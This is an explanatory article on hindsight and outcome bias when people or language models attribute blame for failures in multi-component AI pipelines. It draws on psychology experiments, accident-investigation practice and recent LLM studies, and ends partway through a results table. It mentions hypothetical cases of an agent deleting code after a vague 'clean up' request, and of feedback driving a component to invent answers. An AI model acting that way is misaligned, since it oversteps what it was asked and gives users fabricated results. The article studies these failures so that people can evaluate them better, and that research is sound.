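# Hindsight bias in AI failure analysis: why evaluators blame components for facts they were never given

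## What an evaluator knows that a component did not

Hindsight bias in AI failure analysis is a reviewer's tendency to blame one part of an AI system for lacking a fact it never received. The reviewer has the right answer and the whole record of the failed run, while the part had only its instructions and a few paragraphs of input. Psychologists have studied the same error in people since the 1970s. It has become a practical problem in AI because developers, and increasingly language models working for them, use these records to decide what to repair.

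### Pipelines, traces and the search for the faulty part

Many AI systems are pipelines, also called "compound AI systems", in which several programs pass text to one another. Each program is a component with its own instructions and input. Most components are language models, and their instructions are written text called a prompt. In *TextResNet*, a paper on improving pipelines automatically, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that answers questions using Wikipedia. The first component rewrites the question, the second extracts search keywords, the third, a retriever, fetches passages, the fourth writes hints, and the fifth writes the answer.

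A shared store holds every output so far, but each of these components receives only the fields it has declared in advance that it needs. This keeps inputs short. It also means that a component near the end of the chain can lack a fact that an earlier component had in its input, or that no component ever had.

A trace is the record of what each component received and produced in one run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call it a "trajectory" in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, an overview of how to test and debug agents, which are language models that work in steps and call tools such as a search engine. They list the contents of each step as the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action actually taken, and whatever the environment returned. The trace of a long task can run to more than a hundred thousand tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

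*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines failure attribution as identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. A wrong final output is seldom enough to identify them. A conventional program often halts with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can continue without any sign of trouble. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50.

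An attribution helps a developer debug a system by identifying which component failed. A system can also use one without a developer, by restarting an agent from the faulty step with a note on what went wrong, or by storing a lesson from the failure for later tasks. A prompt optimizer uses written feedback on components' failures to rewrite their prompts. In Huang and colleagues' version, a language model reads a component's input and output and writes the feedback, and a second model call turns a batch of feedback into a new prompt.

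Mistakes in the attribution carry over into all of these uses. A developer may edit a component that was working, or the system may store a false lesson that affects later runs. Huang and colleagues call one kind of damage "downstream over-correction", in which feedback pushes a component to compensate for an earlier error even though its own output was faithful to its input.

### A museum page without a date

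A hypothetical pipeline has two components. The retriever takes a question and returns one page from a collection. The answer writer takes the question and that page, and has instructions to answer in one sentence using only the page. A user asks what year a small clock museum opened.

The retriever returns the museum's visitor page, which gives the address, the ticket prices, a description of the collection and a line about the founder, a watchmaker who retired in 1973. The page doesn't state or imply the year the museum opened. The answer writer outputs, "The page does not say when the museum opened."

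The reference answer, the one taken as correct for the task, is 1974. The run's answer is different, so the scorer counts the run as a failure. A person or language model, called the evaluator, then reads the trace to say what went wrong.

| Item | Answer writer's input | Evaluator's material |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | yes | yes |
| The answer writer's instructions | yes | yes |
| The visitor page | yes | yes |
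| The retriever's instructions and input | no | yes |
| The answer writer's finished output | no | yes |
| The score (failed) | no | yes |
| The reference answer (1974) | no | yes |

Suppose the evaluator writes that the answer writer should have answered 1974. The year is right, but it appears only in the last row of the table, a row the answer writer had no access to.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), a study of how people rate other people's decisions, distinguishes three kinds of information that are useful for sorting such a table. Joint Information is what both the decision maker and the judge have, here the question, the instructions and the page. Judge Information is what only the judge has, such as the score and the reference answer. Actor Information is what only the decision maker had. When the evaluator has a trace, there is little Actor Information,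 but there is some, because a language model has facts from its training that no trace lists. If the user had asked about the Louvre, the answer writer might have produced the year without a page. In the example, the museum is obscure and the answer writer was told to use only the page, which rules this out, but an evaluator cannot always rule it out with real traces.

Baron and Hershey allow judges one legitimate use of the outcome, which is to treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision when they know little about what the decision maker knew. The result becomes weaker evidence as judges learn more about what the decision maker knew. An evaluator who can see the component's full input can check directly whether it included the date, so the label "failed" adds almost no evidence.

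The evaluator's advantage over the component also depends on how the analysis is set up. Zhang and colleagues had three human experts label the failures in their collection, then tested whether language models could reproduce the labels, with the reference answer in some trials and without it in others. The trials with the answer reflect ordinary development, where programmers debug on tasks whose answers they already have. Some models received the complete log at once, while others received it one step at a time and had to judge each step before seeing the rest of the run.

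### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the curse of knowledge

Psychology and economics have three names for errors of this family, and the museum case separates them fairly well.

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) define the bias as the belief, formed once an outcome is known, that it was easier to predict than it really was. They divide it into misremembering one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"), feeling that the event was inevitable, and feeling that one could have foreseen it. An evaluator who made no forecast has nothing to misremember, so the other two are the ones to watch for. In the museum case, the evaluator rereads the visitor page with 1974 in mind and stops at the founder's retirement in 1973. That line now looks like a clue, because he opened his museum a year later. Without the answer, the same line is compatible with an opening in 1965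 or 1990. The evaluator may sincerely believe the clue was there all along. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) centers its definition on this failure to notice how much learning of an event has changed one's view.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome when the evaluator already has all the relevant information the decision maker had. Suppose the answer writer in the museum case instead ignores its instructions and guesses a year in two runs with the same page. It guesses 1974 in one run, which passes, and 1968 in the other, which fails. An evaluator who approves of the first guess and faults the second shows outcome bias, because both were equally unsupported. The evaluator may do this even while conceding that nobody could have got the year from that page. In practice, the run that passed may never be reviewed, because failure analysis starts from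 failures. Baron and Hershey observe that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

The curse of knowledge concerns one party's picture of what another party knows. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, introduced the term, which they credit to Robin Hogarth, for the inability of better-informed people to ignore their extra information when they predict the judgments of the less informed. They also gave it a formal statement. Let I₀ be the smaller body of information and I₁ the larger one, which contains all of I₀. Let X be the quantity in question, and E(X | I₀) the best estimate of X that I₀ allows. Someone who holds I₁ and wants to predict the estimate of someone who holds only I₀ ought to arrive at E(X | I₀), because the additional information is irrelevant to that task. The curse pulls the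 prediction toward the better-informed estimate:

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

The weight w measures the strength of the curse of knowledge. At w = 0, the informed party correctly judges what the other party knows, and at w = 1, it assumes the other party shares all of its knowledge.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that X equals 1 if the museum opened in 1974 and 0 otherwise. The evaluator has the reference answer, so its estimate of X is 1. Someone who had read only the visitor page might consider a hundred years equally likely, which gives 1974 a probability of 0.01. An evaluator with w = 0.3 would put the answer writer's justified confidence in 1974 at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.31. That estimate is about thirty times too high, and it makes the writer's failure to mention 1974 begin to look careless.

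Blaming a component for a fact it never received is this third error, a failure to reconstruct what another party knew. The component has not failed to forecast an event, and the evaluator need not favor good results to make the mistake. Huang and colleagues call it "hindsight bias" when they warn their evaluator against it, and psychologists use the term broadly enough to cover it. Birch and Bernstein, in *What can children tell us about hindsight bias*, describe a single tendency to let current knowledge affect one's reasoning about a more naive state of mind, whether one's own in the past or somebody else's. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, treat the two terms as names for the same difficulty. The children they discuss erred in only one direction, overestimating how far others shared their knowledge but not how far others shared their ignorance.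 If evaluators of traces behave similarly, they will tend to blame components too much.

Outcome bias should be kept separate because an evaluator could reconstruct exactly what the answer writer knew and still mark it down for the run's failure. None of the three definitions requires a human evaluator. Each compares a verdict with the one that the smaller body of information would support, and a language model's verdicts can be compared this way whatever process produces them.

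### The fair question

Roese and Vohs open their review with a malpractice case. A physician examines an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye and finds no tumor. A later X-ray clearly shows one, and a second physician, testifying from that later image, says the first should have seen it. The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment now, but it is an unreasonable standard for judging the earlier reading. Roese and Vohs note that the law of many nations likewise judges defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time.

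The fair test of a pipeline component is whether a competent component with the same input and instructions would have done better. Keeping the input the same excludes the reference answer and everything else that only the evaluator has. Keeping the instructions the same means that an evaluator can't fault an answer writer confined to one page for not searching the web. The comparison is with a competent component because otherwise whatever this one did would set the standard. If the visitor page had given the opening year in its last line, a competent answer writer would have found it, so missing it would have been a local fault, an error the component made with the input it had.

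No competent answer writer could have extracted 1974 from the page. The more likely diagnosis is an upstream fault, an error that reached the component through its input. But the retriever should be judged by the same standard, and the trace does not show whether any page in the collection gives the year. A competent retriever might have returned such a page if one exists. If none does, neither component is to blame and the collection needs improving.

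When an agent failed to find something on the web, Zhang and colleagues' human annotators had to visit the sites themselves to see whether the information was unavailable or the agent had missed it. Labeling 184 failures took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their annotations. Developers would understandably like a language model to do this work.

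The fair question is easily confused with the causal question of whether the run would have succeeded if the component had produced something else. Zhang and colleagues base their definition of a "decisive error" on the causal question. An error is decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, turns failure into success. The museum run would succeed if the answer writer's sentence were replaced with 1974, so causation alone cannot clear the answer writer. The definition has two safeguards. It selects the earliest error when several are decisive, and it applies only to actions that the evaluator already considers mistakes. The second safeguard depends on someone having already judged the component fairly.

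The evaluator can still use the year for some purposes. A developer who knows that the answer is 1974 can tell which fact went missing and search the collection for it. But the year causes problems when it enters the verdict on the answer writer and that verdict is passed to a prompt optimizer. The optimizer that Huang and colleagues describe is instructed to leave specific answers out of the new prompt and write general rules instead. From "should have answered 1974" it might well derive a rule such as "always give a year", which would instruct the answer writer to invent one the next time a page lacks the date.

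## How knowing the outcome changes a human reviewer's verdict

Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgment by telling some people how a story ended and withholding the ending from others. In the earliest experiments, participants estimated how likely an event had seemed beforehand. In later ones, they judged whether someone had made a good decision, which is closer to what an evaluator does with a trace.

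### Estimating what someone else could have foreseen

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three of them. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of those groups were told something false. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four endings based on the passage.

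| Ending of the war | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four different events. In all 24, students who had been told the ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. But only about 2 percent of the students who had been told the ending called it certain.

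In Fischhoff's other two experiments, students answered questions to which the ending was irrelevant, so they could not justify a higher estimate by saying that the ending had taught them something about the war. In the second experiment, 80 students who had been given an ending were asked to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original effect. In the third, 94 students predicted the answers of other students who had not learned the ending. Those who knew the ending gave predictions 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

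The third experiment is the closest to failure attribution because participants judged what another party could have concluded from a given text. In the second experiment, however, there was almost no effect for the Gurkha war, and estimates for two of its endings fell slightly. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 73 percent of the informed group gave a higher estimate than the average uninformed participant. The failures are a 2024 study by Pinto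 and a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, who concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who had learned a result made judgments about the future. With 608 participants, they found a smaller effect, d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias seems to be real and moderate in size, though a particular experiment may miss it.

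Experiments other than Fischhoff's vignettes also show that people misjudge what others know. Camerer and colleagues tested whether money or practice would remove this error, known as the curse of knowledge. They asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from an analyst's report on each. Other participants later saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and guessed the first group's average prediction. Those who worked alone earned a dollar for every guess within 10 percent of that average.

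Participants who knew the companies' actual earnings still guessed too close to those earnings when they estimated the first group's average prediction. Telling them the correct average after each company made no measurable difference. The bias was about half as large among participants who traded assets whose payout depended on that average, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Participants who did not know the earnings guessed the average without systematic error, so the bias came from knowing the outcome. An evaluator reading traces is like the participants who worked alone, but it usually lacks the feedback they had, because nobody tells it afterward what the component could have worked out.

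### Rating the same decision after good and bad results

Baron and Hershey studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of a decision, rather than their estimate of what was foreseeable. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. On average, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably narrowed the gap.

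Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey therefore switched to gambles and told participants that the decision maker had no other relevant information. In one case, a man could choose between a sure $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he took the sure $200. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

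In their last experiment, the better outcome went with the worse decision. A partner drew cards for both players, and a red card won each of them $20. The partner drew first from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. A red card on the first draw was a reason to stay with the unknown deck, so a partner who switched after losing had decided better than one who switched after winning. The students still favored the winner. When the partner won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them in future and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

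Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). The study used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without being told the outcome, so the data cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

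They also asked whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation. The average answer, on a five-point scale, was 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small, but it matters because the fair way to judge a component is to ask what a competent one would have done with the same input. An evaluator who knows the run failed may expect more of that competent component than the input allows.

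Of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in their first experiment, seven said that a rater should ignore the outcome. In the replication, most of the online participants thought a rater should take it into account, and only 44 said otherwise. Part of the replication's larger effect may therefore come from what people believe a good evaluation is, and not from a mistake they would want corrected. Those 44 still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. That gap is substantial, but the estimate is rough because the group is so small.

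### Expert reviewers and written records

Professionals reading real files may judge differently from students judging hypothetical patients. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practicing anesthesiologists the records of 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study, and each saw only one version of any case. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

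Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. More severe injuries brought significantly harsher ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Some of this may not be error. Case files are incomplete, so a reviewer could reasonably suspect that a permanent injury is evidence of a lapse the file omits. Baron and Hershey's gambles rule out that explanation, but the anesthesia cases do not. Such verdicts are still a problem for anyone who acts on them, because reviewers rated identical care differently based on a detail the researchers had made up.

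Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers, later presented this work and a companion study at an international meeting on anesthesia safety. Cooper summarizes the talk in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. In the companion study, pairs of reviewers independently judged the same insurance claims. They agreed only slightly about cases with temporary injuries, and fairly well about those with permanent ones. They may have agreed more about permanent injuries simply because reviewers tend to condemn the care that preceded them. By the same reasoning, agreement between two evaluators who both have the reference answer is weak evidence that the component they blame was at fault.

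### How the outcome enters the judgment

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event. This happens so easily that they don't notice it, and afterward they cannot remove the outcome from their thinking. The process has three parts, only some of which require the reviewer to remember judging the case before.

Knowing the outcome changes how people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. According to Fischhoff, they reconstructed their estimates from knowledge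 that now included the outcome. This error requires an earlier forecast, so it could affect a developer who expected a pipeline to fail on certain questions, but not an evaluator opening an unfamiliar trace.

Knowing the outcome can also change which details seem important to anyone reading a record. The passage on the Gurkha war mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had not been told an ending rated the relevance of this detail at 4.28 on average on a seven-point scale. Those told that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

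Camerer and colleagues give an example from their company reports. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. To a reader who knows the 1980 earnings, that reduction looks like an obvious clue because it accounts for nearly the whole rise. A reader without the 1980 figure has much less reason to single it out. The line about the founder's retirement in the museum example could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

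Finally, the selected details form a story that leads to the known ending. Fischhoff suggests that people may reason backward from the outcome, and compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost. They may also begin by treating what happened as 100 percent probable and then adjust downward too little. Neither process depends on the person's own memory. Evaluators of AI failures are especially prone to reasoning backward, since they start with a failed run and search back through the trace for the failure's origin.

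There is less evidence for these mechanisms than for the bias itself. Fischhoff proposed them to explain results he already had. Baron and Hershey tested the second, shifting attention, directly by asking students to rate the arguments for and against each decision. After good outcomes, students gave more weight to the arguments in favor when a physician had chosen surgery. They did not do so when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. Baron and Hershey concluded that shifting attention explains only part of outcome bias.

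People may judge a decision by its outcome partly because bad results often do follow from bad decisions, and they apply that rule even when they have better information. Some study participants seemed to regard luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Warning people about hindsight bias does not reliably prevent it. *I knew it all along* recounts a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff in which participants still showed the bias after learning about it and being told to avoid it.

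### The answer of accident investigation

Accident investigators face the same difficulty with higher stakes, and they respond by changing the questions they ask in a review. Fischhoff has said that much of the inspiration for his dissertation came from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the attack on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," and described how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

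The safety researchers Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Richard Cook have developed this point into a method. It starts from the local rationality principle, which holds that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time. If an operator's action looks absurd, the investigator should assume that the reconstruction is still incomplete. The investigator then establishes what information had reached the operator at each point, what else needed attention, and which goals conflicted, before asking why the action seemed reasonable.

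A commentary printed with the reprint of Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues, who say that reviewers who know the outcome simplify the practitioner's problem and overlook its dilemmas and uncertainties, which "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear." The commentary contrasts two ways of making a system safer. One is to reconstruct past events to find and remove the causes of errors. The other is to study the constraints people work under and try to make the relevant ones easier to see. The first is more exposed to hindsight bias because it depends on an accurate reconstruction of the past, but the bias can affect both.

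Many software companies apply this principle by holding a blameless post-mortem after an outage. The people involved write down what they saw, believed and did, and the group looks for changes to the system. They are assured that nobody will be punished for what they write, partly because people who fear punishment hide facts. At the meeting Cooper reported on, William Runciman, who ran an incident-reporting scheme covering 80 Australian hospitals, similarly said he preferred to learn from reported incidents because so much information is withheld after an actual accident. About 40 percent of the events in his scheme had no undesirable outcome, so its reviewers also examined decisions that happened to end well.

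Another speaker, John Lunn, worked on a British inquiry into deaths after surgery. The inquiry had stopped searching for the "causes" of anesthetic deaths, because reviewers' judgments varied too much.

Investigators tend to stop looking once they have settled on a culprit, which is a reason to use blameless review for language model pipelines as well as for people. In the museum example, an evaluator who blames the answer writer may never check whether the collection contains the date. The other reason for blameless review, that people may withhold information if they fear punishment, does not apply to a language model, because its trace is recorded whether or not anyone blames it.

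The local rationality principle is a rule for conducting investigations, not an experimental finding. Investigators can use it to find the right evidence, but not to predict what that evidence will show. Some operators, for example, do overlook clearly visible warnings. Baron and Hershey's more modest advice, which is compatible with the principle, is to reanalyze a decision that turned out badly from the decision maker's position at the time.

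### When an outcome is real evidence

One objection is that results are some evidence of how good a decision was. Surgeons whose patients keep dying deserve scrutiny, and an employer would be foolish to ignore results altogether. Bayes's rule shows when this objection holds.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 percent of answer writers are careless. Careless ones fail on 60 percent of questions and competent ones on 20 percent. An evaluator who sees only that a run failed should update as follows:

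P(careless | failed) / P(competent | failed) = [P(careless) / P(competent)] × [P(failed | careless) / P(failed | competent)]

The first ratio on the right is 1 to 9 and the second is 3, so the odds become 1 to 3. The chance that this writer is careless has risen from 10 to 25 percent, so the evaluator is right to be more suspicious.

An evaluator who reads the visitor page and the instruction to use nothing else can see that a competent writer is certain to fail, because the page doesn't give the year and a competent writer won't invent one. P(failed | competent) is therefore 1, so the second ratio can't be greater than 1 whatever a careless writer would do, and the failure no longer counts against the writer. If careless writers sometimes guess 1974 correctly, the failure counts slightly in the writer's favor.

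An outcome can also be evidence about the world, which matters for the next decision even when it doesn't affect the verdict on the last one. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition is a reason to expect more red cards from it. If the deck is known to be half red and the card is put back each time, the draw gives no reason to change the estimate. Fischhoff similarly describes a judge who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After learning of another Gurkha victory, the judge can reasonably put their chances above 50 percent from then on.

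A developer whose pipeline fails on twenty questions about opening dates has reason to suspect that the collection lacks those dates or that the retriever cannot find them. Either problem is worth fixing.

Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A surgeon under investigation may have such a motive, and results are harder to falsify than recollections. Severe outcomes can justify severe penalties for a similar reason. It is usually hard to establish what someone knew, and the scale of the damage is some clue to how negligent they were. Neither argument has much force when a trace records the component's full input.

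## Evidence that language models misplace blame when they review failures

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the human habit of judging with hindsight. Researchers have tested for this by repeating psychologists' experiments on models, and by giving models the record of a failure and asking who was at fault.

### Hindsight experiments on models

A hindsight test for a model works much like Fischhoff's first experiment, with one prompt that withholds the outcome and another that reveals it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) counts a shift toward the true value in the second prompt's answer as hindsight bias. Unlike a person, a model can answer both prompts afresh, because separate calls to it share no memory.

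*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight published experiments with Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat 70b. One examined hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. The models showed a much larger effect than people did, according to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of how chance failures distort the lessons agents write for themselves.

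Those four models are now several generations old, and their agreement with people varied between experiments. A larger effect also may not mean a larger shift, because a measure such as d divides the shift by the spread of the answers. A model that answers almost identically on every call can therefore show a huge effect after a modest shift.

In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026), Misaki Matsuura and colleagues studied how later data in the prompt affects a model's judgments about patients. Nakayashiki reports that models shown complete clinical timelines made "hindsight-sensitive shifts". A clinical timeline resembles a trace because anyone who reads either to the end knows what followed each step.

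A complete record also makes it much easier to see which evidence mattered. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured this with GPT-5.5 on 181 medical cases. In one condition, the model requested facts about the patient one at a time, without knowing what each request would reveal. In the other, it read the whole case without the reference diagnosis and picked the most useful facts. A fresh call then made a diagnosis from each set of facts.

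The diagnosis was right in 33.1 percent of cases after three requests, and in 73.5 percent with three facts chosen afterward. Part of the difference came from wasted requests. Some repeated an earlier request or matched nothing in the file, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. When Ling limited the facts chosen afterward to the same number, accuracy was still 63.0 percent. In 64.6 percent of cases, six requests did not turn up the fact that the model ranked first once it had seen everything.

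The gap matters for failure analysis, although Ling did not ask the model to blame anyone. An evaluator reading a finished trace may write that an agent should obviously have searched for a certain page, even though the same model might not have thought of that search in the agent's place.

### Outcomes in the prompt and outcomes in memory

An evaluator can get information about an outcome from its prompt or its training data. Developers can partly control the first source, because they decide whether the prompt includes the reference answer, the score and the later steps of the run. But the prompt can still imply the outcome without stating it.

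Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four models different versions of the same hospital cases and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4 percent of the time when given a reconstruction of what the hospital had on record when the patient arrived. Their accuracy was 39.7 percent with the kind of summaries that benchmarks use, which a model writes from notes made after the diagnosis, and 45.3 percent with the history in the discharge summary itself.

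Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left these gaps almost unchanged. The texts still contained telling details, such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the gut. Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor could have learned some of those details by talking to the patient on arrival.

A pipeline's trace is less prone to this problem because software records each step before anyone knows how the run will end. But if a model that knows the run failed summarizes a long trace for the evaluator, the details it selects may suggest which component to blame, even if the summary never mentions the reference answer.

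*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested the second leak, knowledge from training. The study gave 15 models monthly economic data as published at the time and asked them to predict the market's direction. One version of the prompt omitted the date and anything that would identify it, and another added only the date. Jia then compared how pessimistic each model was about crisis months, such as late 2008, and about calm years.

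Adding the date made that difference significantly larger in all six models from the 2026 generation and in four of the five from 2025. It had no significant effect in the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. Jia also gave the data false dates, 66 months from the true ones. In the ten models where the true date had a significant effect, the pessimism followed the false date, so it came from what the model had learned about the period rather than from the figures it was given.

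Withholding the reference answer would keep the evaluator from knowing when the obscure clock museum opened, but a model is likely to remember that the Louvre opened in 1793. The evaluator could then fault an answer writer for omitting a year that appeared in neither of their prompts. Public test questions carry the same risk, since their answers may be in the evaluator's training data.

Comparing an evaluator's verdicts with and without the reference answer measures only the leak from that answer, because the evaluator's training is the same in both conditions. A tester could look for the leak from training by comparing verdicts about famous and invented museums, or by using events from after the model's training ended.

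### The same failure judged by its actor and by a reviewer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, asked models to find the cause of a failure. They were looking for what psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry, people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. For example, someone who arrives late blames the traffic, while the person kept waiting blames laziness.

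Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 200 short traces of failures, each with two plausible causes. In half of them, a user makes a request of an agent, and in the other half, one agent plans the work and another carries it out. In one two-agent example, the first agent asks the second to "clean up the code" in a file with unused functions. The second deletes 12 lines and reports that it has finished. The failure could be blamed on the request for being too vague or on the second agent for not asking what "clean up" meant.

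Each tested model judged every trace twice, once when told in the prompt that it had done the work itself and once when told that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, which is a fault in the agent that did the work, and an external one, such as a vague request or a limit of the environment. The table shows how many traces, out of 100 in each set, each model attributed to an internal cause.

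| Model | User and agent: as reviewer | User and agent: as the agent | Two agents: as reviewer | Two agents: as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99 | 95 | 65 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 73 | 56 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 | 80 | 55 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 85 | 62 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 92 | 77 | 53 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 55 | 61 | 35 |

Every model blamed the agent more often when reviewing a trace than when playing the agent, by between 4 and 26 traces in 100. Some verdicts would change on a second reading even if the role stayed the same, but those chance changes should go equally often in both directions, and these went more often toward blaming the agent as a reviewer. In the two-agent traces, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed the agent 31 times only as a reviewer and 8 times only when playing the agent. GPT-5 had the smallest imbalance in that set, at 23 to 10.

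GPT-5.1 changed its verdict least in the traces with a user, because it blamed the agent from both roles in 94 of the 100. This shows a strong leaning toward faulting the agent rather than the user, but 94% is not an error rate, because Li and colleagues built the traces to have no true answer. In the two-agent traces, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both roles 42 times and an external cause from both roles 32 times.

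The way the traces were generated may explain part of the leaning. The instructions specified a user who omits a requirement that "seems obvious to a human", and a reviewer could reasonably expect a competent assistant to infer it. The instructions also specified a "QA reviewer prompt" for the reviewing role, and quality reviewers normally look for faults in the product.

The asymmetry differs from hindsight bias because both roles read the same trace and neither had a reference answer. But a pipeline's evaluator is usually in the reviewer's position, so it may blame components too readily even when a developer has hidden the answer from it.

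### Labels based on the evidence a component received

Li and colleagues then studied failures whose cause they could check. They built a pipeline much like the one in the museum example, in which the first component retrieves evidence and the second writes a short program to compute the answer from it. The questions came from FinQA, which covers financial data, and Spider, which requires database queries.

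For each question they knew the evidence needed, E_gold, and the correct answer, a*. They compared these with the evidence actually retrieved, E, and the pipeline's answer, â, and labeled the run from the second component's point of view:

| Label | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| External fault | some needed evidence is missing (E_gold ⊄ E) | any |
| Internal fault | all needed evidence is present (E_gold ⊆ E) | wrong (â ≠ a*) |
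| Correct | all needed evidence is present (E_gold ⊆ E) | right (â = a*) |

This rule is close to the fair test, which is what a competent component could have done with the same input. The correct answer affects the label only if the second component had the evidence to find it. In the museum example, the visitor page doesn't give the year, so the answer writer would not be at fault under this rule.

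The rule is cruder than the fair question in that it assigns an external fault whenever evidence is missing, no matter what the second component then does. An answer writer that invented the year 1968 would get the same label as one that reported that the page gave no date. The rule also assumes that E_gold is the only evidence from which the component could have worked out the answer.

Models were poor at assigning these labels when they diagnosed a run from its record. The table compares three of them with Qwen3-4B, a small, 4-billion-parameter model, before and after Li and colleagues trained it for the task. They call the trained version ReTAS.

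| Model | Labels correct, FinQA | Labels correct, Spider |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.7% | 35.1% |
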